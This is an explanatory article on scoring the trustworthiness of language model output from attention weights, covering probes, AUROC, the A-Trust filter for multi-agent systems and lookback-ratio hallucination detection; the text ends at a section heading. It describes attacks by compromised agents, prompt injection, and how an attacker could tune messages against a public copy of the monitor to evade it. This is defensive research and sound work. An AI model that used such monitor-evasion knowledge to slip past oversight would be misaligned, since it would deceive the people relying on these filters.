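# Scoring the trustworthiness of language model outputs from attention weights

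## Attention weights and how a trust score is built from them

Attention-based trust scoring estimates how trustworthy a text is from numbers that a language model computes while processing it. A language model is a neural network that has learned from a large body of writing to predict how a text continues. Its sentences can be fluent but false, so a user cannot judge them by their polish. Trust scoring uses the model's attention weights instead of the wording. These weights are numbers between 0 and 1 that measure how much one piece of the text draws on another. A small classifier takes them and returns the probability of a violation, which is a failure on one trust dimension, such as factual accuracy, logical consistency or bias.

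### Tokens, heads and attention weights

Most current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to every vector. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer.

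Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, reports that the feed-forward network often retrieves facts. A trust score built from attention weights may therefore miss the source of a false claim, because those weights do not record what happens in the feed-forward network.

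Attention runs in parallel units called heads. Each head computes three shorter vectors from each token's hidden state: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token the head may draw on, and divides by the square root of the number of entries in the key. This gives one score per token, which is higher when the query and key match better. The softmax function turns these scores into weights by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total.

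For example, given the four tokens "dogs bark because they", one head might compute scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 when updating "they".

| Token | Score | e to the power of the score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 2 | 7.39 | 0.61 |
| bark | 1 | 2.72 | 0.22 |
| because | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| they | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

The weights sum to 1, apart from rounding. In a model that writes text, a mask removes later tokens from the calculation, so "they" can draw only on itself and the three tokens before it. The head then multiplies each token's value by its weight, adds up the products and contributes the sum to the hidden state of "they". In matrix notation, the operation is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in each key.

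A token with a large weight can still contribute little to the output, because the weight is multiplied by the token's value vector, which may be short. If the value of "dogs" has length 0.1 and the value of "because" has length 5, then "dogs" contributes a vector of length 0.06 and "because" one of length 0.41, although "dogs" has more than seven times the weight. In real models, some tokens, known as attention sinks, receive a disproportionate share of the weight. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on sinks and found that it relied mostly on those with long value vectors, even though its inputs came from the attention weights alone.

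Each head has its own learned queries, keys and values, so it also has its own weights for the same text. An attention map is the table of one head's weights for one text. Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta that many of the experiments use, has 32 layers of 32 heads. For a text of 500 tokens, its 1,024 maps hold 256 million entries, nearly half of which are zero because of the mask.

### From attention maps to a score

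In the published methods, a researcher runs a text through the model, extracts the attention maps, reduces them to a fixed list of numbers, trains a classifier on texts with known labels, and sets a threshold above which a text counts as a violation.

Extraction requires access to the model's internals, which a commercial service that returns only text does not provide. Reduction is necessary because the size of a map varies with the length of the text, while a classifier needs the same number of inputs every time. There are many ways to reduce a map. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (van Dijk, 2026) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far a head's weights are from an even spread over all available tokens. For "they" in the example, the divergence is 0.34. It would be 0 if every token had a weight of 0.25, and 1.39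 if one token had all the weight. Averaging these values over an answer's tokens gives one number per head.

*Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses a different quantity, the lookback ratio, to detect contextual hallucinations, which are statements that the supplied document does not support. The ratio measures how much a head attends to the document relative to what the model has just written. It is the average weight per document token, divided by the sum of that average and the average weight per newly written token. If "dogs bark" were the document and "because they" the model's continuation, the ratio would be 0.417 / (0.417 + 0.083), or about 0.83. Llama-2-7B yields 1,024 such ratios at each step, one per head, and the method averages each head's ratio over the span being tested.

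Every reduction loses information. The divergence keeps how concentrated the weights are but not where they fall, and the lookback ratio keeps the split between document and continuation but not which sentence of the document mattered. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) presents A-Trust, a method that scores six trust dimensions and compresses much further. It averages heads with the same number across all layers, so that 1,024 heads become 32 inputs. This averaging is questionable because head 5 of one layer has no built-in relation to head 5 of the next, so the average may blend heads that do unrelated work. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) points out that the heads within a layer can be reordered, with a matching change to the layer's output step, without changing the layer's computation.

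The next step is to label the outputs used to train the classifier. Chuang and colleagues had Llama-2-7B-Chat write 1,000 news summaries and answer 2,655 questions, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o mark the hallucinated passages. Human reviewers checked 70 summaries and agreed with 97% of GPT-4o's judgements. For factual questions, Van Dijk matched each answer against a reference string instead of using a judge. Labelling errors carry over to the classifier, so if string matching rejects a correct answer because its wording is unusual, the classifier learns to reject it too.

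The classifier is a probe, a small model trained to predict a property from another model's internal values. It is usually a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a coefficient, adds the products and a constant to get z, and converts z into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). For example, suppose a probe has two inputs, the lookback ratios of two heads, with coefficients of −3 and −1 and a constant of 2. A text with ratios of 0.83 and 0.40 has z = 2 − 2.49 − 0.40 = −0.89, which gives a violation probability of 0.29. If the first ratio drops to 0.30, z rises to 0.70 and the probability rises to 0.67. Training searches for the coefficients that best reproduce the labels. With hundreds of heads and limited data, many sets of coefficients fit the labels equally well, some only by luck. Van Dijk therefore adds a penalty on the size of the coefficients, which pushes many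 of them to exactly zero.

Most papers report a probe's quality as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen violation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean text. (Some papers, including van Dijk's and Chuang's, score correctness instead, which only reverses the direction.) Suppose three violations score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three clean texts score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The violation scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

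The figure means little unless the probe is tested on texts it wasn't trained on. *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) follows the common practice of splitting the data into five parts, training on four and testing on the fifth, rotating until each part has been tested, and repeating the process ten times with fresh splits. But all five parts come from the same collection, and an out-of-domain test, on another task or dataset, is harder to pass. When Chuang and colleagues trained their probe on question answering and scored windows of eight tokens, it reached an AUROC of 0.87 on unseen answers and 0.66 on summaries.

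AUROC also needs no threshold, but a working filter does. With the six scores above, a threshold of 0.5 catches two of the three violations and wrongly flags one clean text. A threshold of 0.35 catches all three violations and still flags one clean text, while 0.8 flags no clean texts but catches only one violation. He and colleagues choose the threshold with a formula that amounts to maximising the gap between the share of violations caught and the false violation rate, which is the share of clean texts flagged. Of these three thresholds, 0.35 gives the largest gap.

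The rule does not account for how rare violations can be. In *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026), a study of systems that turn speech into text, one of the models hallucinated in 1,537 of 40,000 training examples, or 3.8%. At that rate, a probe that caught 90% of violations with a false violation rate of 10% would flag about 130 texts in every thousand, and 96 of those flags would be wrong. A probe with these error rates could still have an AUROC above 0.9.

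### Reading a text and writing one

It is easy to confuse two settings in which researchers use this procedure.

In the writing setting, researchers measure a model's attention while it produces the text, as Chuang and colleagues and van Dijk do. The score can then arrive early enough to change the output. In one experiment, Chuang and colleagues let the model draft eight candidates for the next eight tokens, keep the candidate with the best score, and continue from there. The LEMON monitor of Bar-Shalom and colleagues gives a score after every token and can stop an answer partway through, while adding less than 8% to the computation.

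In the reading setting, a reader model processes a finished text, which it may not have written itself. A-Trust (He et al.) feeds messages sent between cooperating AI agents to Llama-3.1-8B, another open Meta model, and records how much weight the last token of the input gives to the message's tokens. In one experiment the agents ran on GPT-4o, whose attention maps OpenAI does not release. Using a separate reader avoids the need for those maps, but it measures a different model from the one that wrote the messages.

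A trust score can use attention weights from the model that wrote the text or from a model that reads it afterwards. The computation is nearly the same in both settings. A token's weights depend only on that token and earlier ones, so a model that rereads its own answer after the same prompt computes the same weights it computed while writing. But the writing model's attention is part of the process that produced the words, so it may show signs of how that process went wrong. When a different model reads the text, a false claim can affect its attention only through what that model has learned and what the surrounding text supplies. Good results in one setting are therefore weak evidence about the other.

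In both settings, the probe is specific to the model whose attention it was trained on. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B each have 32 layers of 32 heads, but when Bar-Shalom and colleagues computed the lookback feature in both models for the same hallucinated token, the correlation between matching positions was only 0.04. A probe moved from one model to the other would therefore apply its coefficients to the wrong heads. LEMON is designed to avoid this problem.

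### Predicting a violation and explaining an answer

A high AUROC supports the claim that attention predicts violations, but it doesn't establish that attention explains them, meaning that the model wrote what it did because of where its weights fell. Such an explanation has to be faithful, which means identifying what caused the output and not only what seems plausible to a person. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the gap between prediction and explanation to a limit of probes, which can show that some information is present in a model's internal values but not that the model uses it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) would therefore use probes only to generate hypotheses, which need to be confirmed by further work, such as intervening on the network to see whether the output changes.

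Van Dijk claims only a predictive signal, and the experiments on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, show how far that can be from an explanation of what the model did. A probe given only attention over the prompt, before the model had generated any of the answer, still reached an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.87 for attention over the answer. Part of the signal must therefore come from the question, perhaps because it is obscure or ambiguous, and that part cannot show where the answer went wrong. When Van Dijk removed the 50 heads with the largest coefficients from the probe's inputs, the AUROC rose from 0.858 to 0.872. The coefficients are therefore a poor guide even to which heads the prediction needs, let alone to what the model did.

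If a score is used only to filter outputs, it may be enough that it predicts which ones are trustworthy. Telling a user that the model "ignored the third paragraph" relies on a stronger claim, that attention weights show what influenced the model. When a separate model reads the finished text, its attention weights can't show why the text was written that way, because that model didn't write it. Vaswani and colleagues suggested in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer that attention could make models more interpretable. Within two years, researchers were disputing whether it does, as Barez and colleagues recount.

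People who build attention probes believe a small classifier can extract a usable signal of trustworthiness from attention weights with little computation. Critics argue that the weights do not show a model's reasons, even if they predict trustworthiness. Others think different signals work better: hidden states (as in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, 2026), output token probabilities, agreement among repeated answers, or ratings from an LLM judge, which is a language model instructed to rate the text.

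## The case that attention reveals several kinds of untrustworthiness

Most attention probes test for one fault, usually a false or unsupported statement. A-Trust, the method of He and colleagues, scores a text on six trust dimensions, all from the same 32 attention measurements. *To trust or not to trust*, which they posted in June 2025 under a different title, makes the strongest case that attention carries a general signal of trustworthiness, partly because they also used the scores to protect groups of cooperating AI agents from malicious messages.

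In such a group, each agent is a language model with a role, and the agents solve a task by sending each other text. He and colleagues observe that an agent trusts every incoming message equally, so one compromised agent can mislead the rest. A-Trust scores each message, and a trust management system built around A-Trust either lets the message through or blocks it.

### Six ways a message can fail

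The six dimensions derive from the philosopher Paul Grice's theory of human conversation. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), Grice argued that people who talk to each other normally assume the other is cooperating. He used four groups of maxims to describe a cooperative speaker, who gives as much information as the purpose requires and no more (quantity), says only what they believe and have evidence for (quality), keeps to the point (relation), and is clear, brief and orderly (manner).

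He and colleagues turn this into six properties of a text:

- Factual accuracy: the claims are true and agree with known facts.
- Logical consistency: the argument holds together and does not contradict itself.
- Relevance: the text addresses the question or task.
- Bias: the language is balanced and free of prejudice.
- Clarity: the ideas are precise, without vagueness or padding.
- Language quality: the grammar, spelling and punctuation are correct and the prose is fluent.

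A-Trust's dimensions match Grice's maxims only loosely. Relevance matches relation, and clarity matches manner, but bias and language quality have no obvious counterpart. Factual accuracy resembles quality, but Grice's maxim concerns sincerity, so a speaker who passes on a falsehood in good faith has not lied. A-Trust scores only the text, so a high score for a factual violation is not evidence that an agent meant to deceive.

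He and colleagues also call the dimensions orthogonal, meaning that they vary independently, but only some of them do. Accurate trivia about honey, given in answer to a sum about apples, is irrelevant without being false. But a text that asserts a claim and later denies it fails on both logic and fact, since one of the two statements must be false. A stereotype presented as a fact is often both biased and wrong. This overlap matters for the claim that attention reveals several distinct faults, because a probe named after one fault may partly detect another.

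### A dataset of deliberate failures

He and colleagues built Trust Violation, a dataset of more than 20,000 texts, to train the probes. The factual claims come from FEVER, a collection of statements that annotators checked against Wikipedia, and the biased texts from StereoSet, a collection for measuring stereotypes in language models. The researchers had GPT-4o write most of the rest, prompting it to violate one dimension of trustworthiness at a time and leave the others intact. For logic, for instance, they asked for grammatical and factually plausible answers with contradictions or flawed reasoning.

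Each item pairs a context with a message from an agent called "Solver 1". In one item without a violation, the context is a question about tall giraffes that survive a change in their environment, and the solver explains natural selection in two paragraphs. In a factual violation, the solver says only that Kim Jong-il is alive. In a relevance violation, the question is how much money Walter makes from selling his remaining apples, and the solver talks about ancient honey, pottery and monarch butterflies.

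The dataset also includes computer code. For the language quality examples, GPT-4o took working Python functions and removed colons, broke the indentation and chose clumsy names. For the logic examples, it kept the code well formed but changed what it did, so that a function meant to recognise even numbers recognised odd ones.

This procedure makes labeling easy, since the instruction given to GPT-4o also serves as the label. But the label then records what GPT-4o was supposed to do, which may differ from what it did, and no human ratings check whether the two match. For example, the logic prompt asks for clear and impactful errors, but one of its examples changes the stopping condition of a factorial function from 0 to 1. The altered function still gives the right answer for every positive whole number and fails only when the input is 0.

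Deliberate violations are also likely to be blatant. A model told to be vague will be vaguer than a careless writer, and one told to go off topic may never address the question. Good results on Trust Violation therefore show that attention can detect gross failures, which is easier than spotting a single slip in an otherwise good answer.

### From one message to six scores

A-Trust's default reader model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each. It receives the role description of an honest agent, the task, the earlier messages and then the message to score.

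For a message of n tokens, write a₁ to aₙ for the weights that the last token of this input gives them in one head. A-Trust takes their geometric mean:

g = (a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose the message has three tokens, with weights of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.04. Their product is 0.000008, and its cube root is 0.02, so g = 0.02 for that head. The ordinary average is slightly higher, about 0.023.

The two averages diverge when the reader model gives very little attention to part of the message. If the middle weight drops from 0.01 to 0.0001, the ordinary average falls only to 0.020, while the geometric mean falls to 0.004. A high g therefore requires some attention to every token, and one neglected word can lower it sharply. Since the weights in a head sum to 1, g also cannot exceed 1/n, so text length affects the score.

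A-Trust then averages g over the 32 layers for each head number. If head 5 has a geometric mean of 0.02 in half of the layers and 0.04 in the other half, the fifth input to the classifier is 0.03. This step may blend unrelated heads, but it means each probe needs only 32 coefficients and a constant. All six probes together have 198 adjustable numbers, so they are less likely to overfit than if they used 1,024 separate heads.

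The probes are six one-vs-rest logistic regressions. The relevance probe, for instance, learns to separate 1,500 irrelevant texts from relevant texts, some of which are false, biased or badly written. This is a sensible way to test whether attention reveals distinct kinds of untrustworthiness. A probe trained only to separate irrelevant texts from perfect ones might learn to recognise any kind of bad text, and including texts with other faults makes it more likely to learn what is specific to irrelevance.

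There is some reason to expect different faults to show up in different heads. He and colleagues cite earlier discoveries of heads with specialised jobs, such as induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help to repeat what followed it, and successor heads, which help a model move from Monday to Tuesday or from one number to the next. They plotted the attention to each kind of violation and saw similar patterns in Llama and two models from other companies, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma3-4B. They consider Gemma3-4B less suitable because its 8 heads per layer provide only 8 inputs.

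A-Trust also draws on Attention Tracker, a method for detecting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the data a model is processing. Attention Tracker measures the share of a head's attention that goes to the user's instruction. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that Attention Tracker selects heads in which this share drops clearly under attack. A head qualifies if its average share on harmless inputs, minus k standard deviations, is greater than its average on malicious inputs plus k standard deviations. For example, a head with averages of 0.60 and 0.30 and standard deviations of 0.05 qualifies at k = 2, because 0.50 is greater than 0.40.

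Attention Tracker needs labelled examples for this selection, although its developers describe it as training-free. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* found in its experiments that detection could be poor when those examples did not match the actual task, especially with agents working over several turns. A-Trust has the same risk because it is trained on deliberate failures generated by GPT-4o and then used on live conversations between agents.

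### Where to draw the line

He and colleagues set each probe's threshold to maximise the share of violations caught plus the share of clean texts passed, minus the shares of clean texts flagged and violations missed.

The sum is simpler than it looks. Let V be the share of violations caught and F the false violation rate. The share of clean texts passed is then 1 − F, and the share of violations missed is 1 − V. The sum becomes

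V + (1 − F) − F − (1 − V) = 2(V − F)

The difference V − F is Youden's index, a standard measure for medical tests. It is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for one that flags violations and clean texts at the same rate.

| Dimension | Threshold | Violations caught | False violation rate | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.73 | 99% | 2% | 0.97 |
| Clarity | 0.95 | 98% | 9% | 0.89 |
| Language quality | 0.70 | 95% | 6% | 0.89 |
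| Logical consistency | 0.60 | 95% | 9% | 0.86 |
| Bias | 0.35 | 93% | 10% | 0.83 |
| Factual accuracy | 0.56 | 91% | 33% | 0.58 |

The raw scores cannot be compared across dimensions because the thresholds differ so much. For example, a message that scored 0.65 on all six dimensions would count as illogical, biased and false, but also as relevant, clear and well written.

The exact cut-off matters less. For logic, He and colleagues tried values around 0.60. At 0.70, the probe detects 91% of violations instead of 95%, and the false violation rate falls from 9% to 6%. Twice Youden's index falls negligibly, from about 1.72 to 1.69.

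The probe is weakest on factual accuracy. To catch 91% of false texts, it flags a third of the texts without a factual violation. He and colleagues suggest that the reader model sometimes lacks the knowledge to check a claim. The order of the table fits that explanation. The model needs only the two texts to detect that a message about honey does not answer a question about apples. But detecting that Kim Jong-il is not alive requires a fact from outside the texts, and the model's attention can reflect the error only if the model has learned that fact.

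All these figures come from Trust Violation, the dataset that He and colleagues also used to set the thresholds. They are good evidence that the six kinds of deliberate failure leave different traces in Llama's attention. The tests with agents partly answer the harder question of whether the traces appear in messages that nobody wrote to fit the categories.

### Filtering the messages between agents

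He and colleagues assembled small groups of agents, each running on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and connected them in a chain, in a tree where lower agents report to higher ones, or in a complete network where every agent can talk to every other. The agents worked on physics questions that had been kept out of Trust Violation, multi-step reasoning questions, competition mathematics and short programming tasks.

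They then ran four published attacks on the groups. One alters messages in transit so that the group refuses to do its task. The other three spread errors by corrupting an agent's role description, rewriting the messages it sends, or feeding it misinformation. The probes had not been trained specifically on these attacks, so this is a better test than the one reported in the thresholds table.

For comparison, He and colleagues built the same filter with two other scores, perplexity and a prompting baseline. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If the model gives the three tokens of a message probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their geometric mean is 0.25, and the perplexity is 1 / 0.25 = 4. Fluent, predictable text has low perplexity whether or not it is true. For the prompting baseline, they asked a model to rate the message from 0% to 100% on each of the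 six dimensions and briefly justify each rating.

Across 48 combinations of attack, task and network, A-Trust detected between 77% and 90% of malicious messages, while the baselines detected between 43% and 68%. A-Trust came first in every combination. He and colleagues report no error bars, but chance is unlikely to explain such large and consistent gaps.

A filter can always catch more by flagging more, so the detection rates need to be read alongside the false alarm rates. A-Trust flagged 6.7% to 9.6% of clean messages, perplexity 2.3% to 6.3%, and prompting 4.2% to 10.1%. Some of perplexity's disadvantage may therefore come from a stricter threshold. A stricter threshold can't explain prompting's disadvantage in every setting. On physics questions in a chain, prompting flagged more clean messages than A-Trust (9.4% against 7.1%) but caught far fewer of the messages altered to cause refusals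 (53% against 84%).

He and colleagues calculated the clean rates using only messages from tasks that the group went on to solve correctly. The rates therefore leave out honest messages from failed attempts, which are more likely to contain mistakes. They are also rates per message, not per task. If solving a task took four messages, and each had an independent 9.6% chance of a false alarm, the system would flag at least one message in about a third of tasks.

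The rates are still surprisingly low. On Trust Violation, the bias probe alone has a false violation rate of 10%, yet here all six dimensions together flag a smaller share of clean messages. A likely reason is that the "clean" texts for the bias probe include false, vague and ungrammatical ones, which are easier to mistake for biased texts than sound messages are. The factual probe also had help in the agent tests.

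For factual accuracy, A-Trust gets help from outside the attention weights. It uses two thresholds, rejecting messages that score above the higher one and sending those that score between the two to Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model connected to web search, for a verdict. The descriptions of the baselines mention no such verifier. Perplexity gives only one score for the whole message, so it has no factual score that could trigger a check. Prompting does give a factual score, so it could have used the verifier. Some of A-Trust's lead may therefore come from Google Search.

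The verifier is unlikely to account for all of A-Trust's lead over the baselines. Messages that push the group to refuse a task usually contain little that a search engine could check, yet A-Trust detected 80% to 87% of them, compared with 43% to 68% for the baselines. Detecting them probably relies more on relevance, the dimension on which the probes do best. The lead on attacks that spread factual errors is harder to attribute to attention without a run that either turns the verifier off or gives every method access to it.

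A-Trust also worked when the agents ran on GPT-4o and Llama only read their messages. He and colleagues did not retrain the probes, yet detection ranged from 79% to 89% on physics and mathematics, with about 5% of clean messages flagged. This is useful evidence for the reading setting because a fairly small open model could detect untrustworthy messages from a stronger one.

Another trial used MetaGPT, in which agents play roles in a software company, such as product manager, architect and engineer. With one role compromised at a time, A-Trust detected 84.5% to 100% of the malicious messages. Two of the detection rates on one set of tasks are 90.9%, which matches ten out of eleven, so that part of the trial may have been small.

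A-Trust is also about 29 times faster than prompting, taking 0.41 seconds on average to score a message compared with 11.71 seconds. Perplexity is about eight times faster still, at 0.053 seconds. The comparison with prompting depends heavily on the prompt, which requires one to three sentences of justification for each of six ratings. Models write one token at a time, so they would finish much sooner if the prompt required only the six numbers. A search by the outside verifier would normally add to A-Trust's time.

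### How much damage the filter prevents

Detecting messages is meant to stop attacks, so He and colleagues also measured how often each attack succeeded. For the attack that aims at refusals, the success rate is the share of tasks the group refuses, which a perfect defence would bring close to zero. For the three attacks that spread errors, it is the share of tasks the group gets wrong.

Agents running on an 8-billion-parameter model get many tasks wrong even without an attacker. A filter that only removes malicious messages cannot correct those mistakes, so it cannot lower the attack success rate below this clean error rate. An attack success rate of 45% may therefore mean that the attack had almost no effect. The averages below, calculated from the results of He and colleagues over all tasks and networks, show the clean error rate next to the attack success rates.

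| Filter | Errors without attack | Errors under error-spreading attacks | Refusals under refusal attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9% | 60.5% | 87.5% |
| Perplexity | 38.6% | 53.6% | 56.1% |
| Prompting | 40.0% | 52.6% | 51.3% |
| A-Trust | 40.1% | 45.3% | 19.8% |

The error-spreading attacks raise the error rate by 22.6 points without a filter and by 7.3 points with the A-Trust filter. A-Trust therefore removes about two thirds of the increase, while each baseline removes about a third. A-Trust has an even larger effect against the refusal attack.

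He and colleagues write that A-Trust reduces the success of the error-spreading attacks by 30% to 60%, but the reductions in their tables run from 12% to 37%. The tabulated figures understate the method's effect because they attribute to the attacker errors that no filter could prevent.

According to the text, A-Trust lowers accuracy by less than 2% in every setting when there is no attack. In the tables, however, errors rise by 0.8 to 4.1 points, and by more than 2 points in six of the twelve settings. The largest increase is for programming in the complete network, where the error rate goes from 28.7% to 32.8%. On 500 mathematics problems, chance alone can easily move an error rate by two points, but errors rose in all twelve settings, so A-Trust probably does increase them. In a system that is rarely attacked, these extra errors could outweigh the benefit.

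He and colleagues also compromised more agents, up to three of the four in the complete network. A-Trust still detected 75% to 84% of malicious messages, but false alarms on clean messages rose from under 10% with one compromised agent to nearly 15%. The reader model processes the earlier messages along with the one it scores, so a conversation full of bad messages may change its attention to a good one. The paper's text again gives a better result than its tables. It puts refusals under the refusal attack below 25% even with three compromised agents, but the tables give about 28%.

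### Keeping a record of each agent

One message is a small sample of an agent's behaviour, so the trust management system also keeps a record for each agent. For every message, it stores the time, the six scores and six flags that mark which thresholds the message crossed. An agent's violation rate on a dimension is the fraction of its messages flagged on that dimension in a given period. Developers can search these records for weak or compromised agents, or let the system respond to the records automatically.

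He and colleagues tested an automatic rule that removes an agent if more than 80% of its messages in its 20 most recent tasks were flagged. The rule removed every compromised agent and no honest one. Refusals under the refusal attack dropped from 19.8% to about 1.5% on average.

The rule rarely catches honest agents because it requires flags on at least 17 of an agent's last 20 messages. If the filter flags 9.6% of an honest agent's messages, about two of the last 20 will be flagged, and reaching 17 by chance would practically never happen. This calculation assumes that false alarms are independent. An honest agent whose role or style regularly triggered one of the probes would collect flags much faster, though no such agent appeared in these tests.

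Catching the compromised agents takes longer. Suppose the filter flags 77% of an agent's messages, the bottom of the range. The chance of at least 17 flags in any given set of 20 is then only about 29%. The agent will probably reach that threshold at some point in a long run of tasks, but it could do harm for well over 20 tasks before then. The filter can therefore catch every compromised agent over a whole experiment and still be slow to catch some of them.

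Removing agents in addition to filtering messages did little against the error-spreading attacks, lowering the average error rate from 45.3% to 44.4%. The agents would make most of the remaining errors even without an attacker, and losing a member may also make the group slightly worse at the task.

An attacker who knows about the records can behave well at first and misbehave later. He and colleagues did not test this, but they argue that the message filter would still catch the later messages and that the change would show up in the record. A-Trust keeps updating its record, which seems to matter. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), which studied a different trust defence, found that attackers could exploit trust scores that were frozen after a trial period, and that further updates largely restored protection. The 80% rule is still lenient, because an agent that sent one bad message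 for every good one would usually stay in the group, leaving only the message filter to block the bad ones.

He and colleagues also consider an attacker who adjusts messages until they pass. They regard this as unrealistic because the attacker would need repeated access to trust scores that stay inside the system. But the default reader is a public model, and they provide their code and data, so an attacker could estimate the scores on a copy without access to the real system. This weakens their argument, and A-Trust has not been tested against such an attack.

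### What the agent tests leave open

The agent tests support the claim that attention can separate malicious messages from ordinary ones. They are weaker evidence that it can distinguish the six dimensions, because a flag counts as a success whichever probe raised it. A false statement that the clarity probe flags by accident scores the same as one that the factual probe flags for being false. The evidence that attention distinguishes several kinds of untrustworthiness therefore comes mainly from Trust Violation, where GPT-4o's instructions defined most of the kinds.

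He and colleagues acknowledge that properties missing from their list could also affect whether agents should trust a message. They tested only groups of agents with roughly equal resources, and leave open what happens when some agents have much more than others.

Subtle faults are the most important limit on trust scoring. He et al. expect A-Trust to work best when a violation is obvious, and advise caution with well-formed messages that closely resemble honest ones. Lower thresholds would catch more of these but also block more good messages. They add that such weak signals usually have a limited effect on the group. That may be true of a slightly slanted phrase, but a small change in the text can have large consequences. A message with one wrong digit in a dose, or a reversed comparison in a program, is still relevant, clear and grammatical, so the check for factual accuracy or logic should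 catch it. The factual accuracy probe already flags a third of sound texts in order to catch the blatant cases.

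## Attention measures that detect factual errors

A-Trust performs worst on factual accuracy, which is also the most studied of its dimensions. Most other measures of factual accuracy use more of the attention maps than A-Trust does, keeping heads from different layers separate and using the attention of every token in an answer.

### Unsupported statements and false statements

A factual error can be a statement that the supplied document does not support, or one that is false. Suppose a news report gives the number of employees at a factory as 400, when the true number is 450. A summary that gives 400 matches the report but is false. A summary that gives 450, which the model may have learned in training, is true but is a contextual hallucination because the number is not in the report. A summary that gives 500 is both false and unsupported by the report.

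Chuang and colleagues avoid this complication by studying cases where the document is correct but the model misstates it. General-knowledge tests usually don't include a document, and researchers count an answer as false if it conflicts with a reference answer. The attention weights contain no facts to check the text against in either case. A probe learns to detect whichever fault its labels mark, so the same measure can detect unsupported statements in one experiment and false ones in another.

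### The lookback ratio

Later papers still use the lookback ratio of Chuang and colleagues for comparison. The ratio is C / (C + N), where C is a head's average attention weight per document token and N is its average attention weight per newly written token. For example, if C is 0.002 and N is 0.006, the ratio is 0.25.

A head can have a low ratio even when most of its attention goes to the document. If the document has 350 tokens and the model has written 50, these averages imply that the head gives 70% of its attention to the document and 30% to the new text. The ratio is low because each new token gets three times as much attention as each document token.

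The average also doesn't show where in the document the attention falls. The first token is often an attention sink. If it received 60% of the head's attention, the other 349 document tokens would share 10%, or about 0.0003 each, and the ratio would still be 0.25. Binkowski and colleagues similarly argue in their 2026 paper on sinks that a sink in the prompt is not evidence that the model used the prompt as a whole.

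Chuang and colleagues compared a probe on the ratio with a probe on hidden states, using the same summaries and answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat. They tested both on passages that GPT-4o had marked as entirely hallucinated or entirely clean, and on windows of eight tokens. The windows are closer to real use, where nobody has marked where an error begins. The table gives the AUROC of each probe, with hidden states taken from layer 28.

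| Trained on | Tested on | Unit of text | Lookback ratio | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Other answers | Marked passages | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Summaries | Other summaries | Marked passages | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Answers | Summaries | Marked passages | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Summaries | Answers | Marked passages | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Answers | Other answers | Windows | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Summaries | Other summaries | Windows | 0.85 | 0.95 |
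| Answers | Summaries | Windows | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Summaries | Answers | Windows | 0.66 | 0.59 |

On marked passages, attention and hidden states perform similarly, and each does better on one of the two transfers between tasks. On windows, hidden states do much better than attention within a task but worse across tasks, which Chuang and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

The 0.97 is odd, though. Windows should be harder than marked passages because one window can mix sound and hallucinated text, and the lookback probe does score lower on them, but the hidden-state probe scores higher. One possible explanation is that windows from the same answer ended up in both the training and the test data, so a probe could recognise the answer by its subject. Hidden states carry far more information about the subject than lookback ratios do. If the data did overlap in this way, the transfer results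 are a better guide to both probes. The lookback ratio has a modest lead in those results, though 0.66 is still weak.

The ratio did better in the experiment that let the probe choose between drafts. Chuang and colleagues trained the lookback probe on one collection of news summaries and tested it on another, XSum, where the share of summaries without a hallucination rose from 49.0% to 58.6%. Hidden-state probes choosing in the same way left the share at 48% to 49%, so drafting several candidates cannot explain the gain by itself. A text classifier trained on about 731,000 examples of whether one text supports another reached 59.0%, and the lookback probe nearly matched it with 1,000 labelled summaries. On question answering, the lookback probe raised accuracy from 71.2% to 74.2%, but the hidden-state probes did almost as well.

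Chuang and colleagues hypothesized that a model hallucinates when it attends too little to the document. Their trained probe only partly supports this, because a high ratio predicts accurate text in some heads and a hallucination in others. When they trained the probe on answers and tested it on summaries, the 100 heads with the most positive coefficients gave an AUROC of 0.75, the 100 with the most negative gave 0.74, and the 100 with the largest coefficients of either sign gave 0.83. They suggest that the positive heads ground the text in the document and the negative heads keep it consistent with itself, but they did not test this. A user therefore cannot treat a low ratio in any one head as a sign of hallucination.

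### From self-attention to Laplacian eigenvalues

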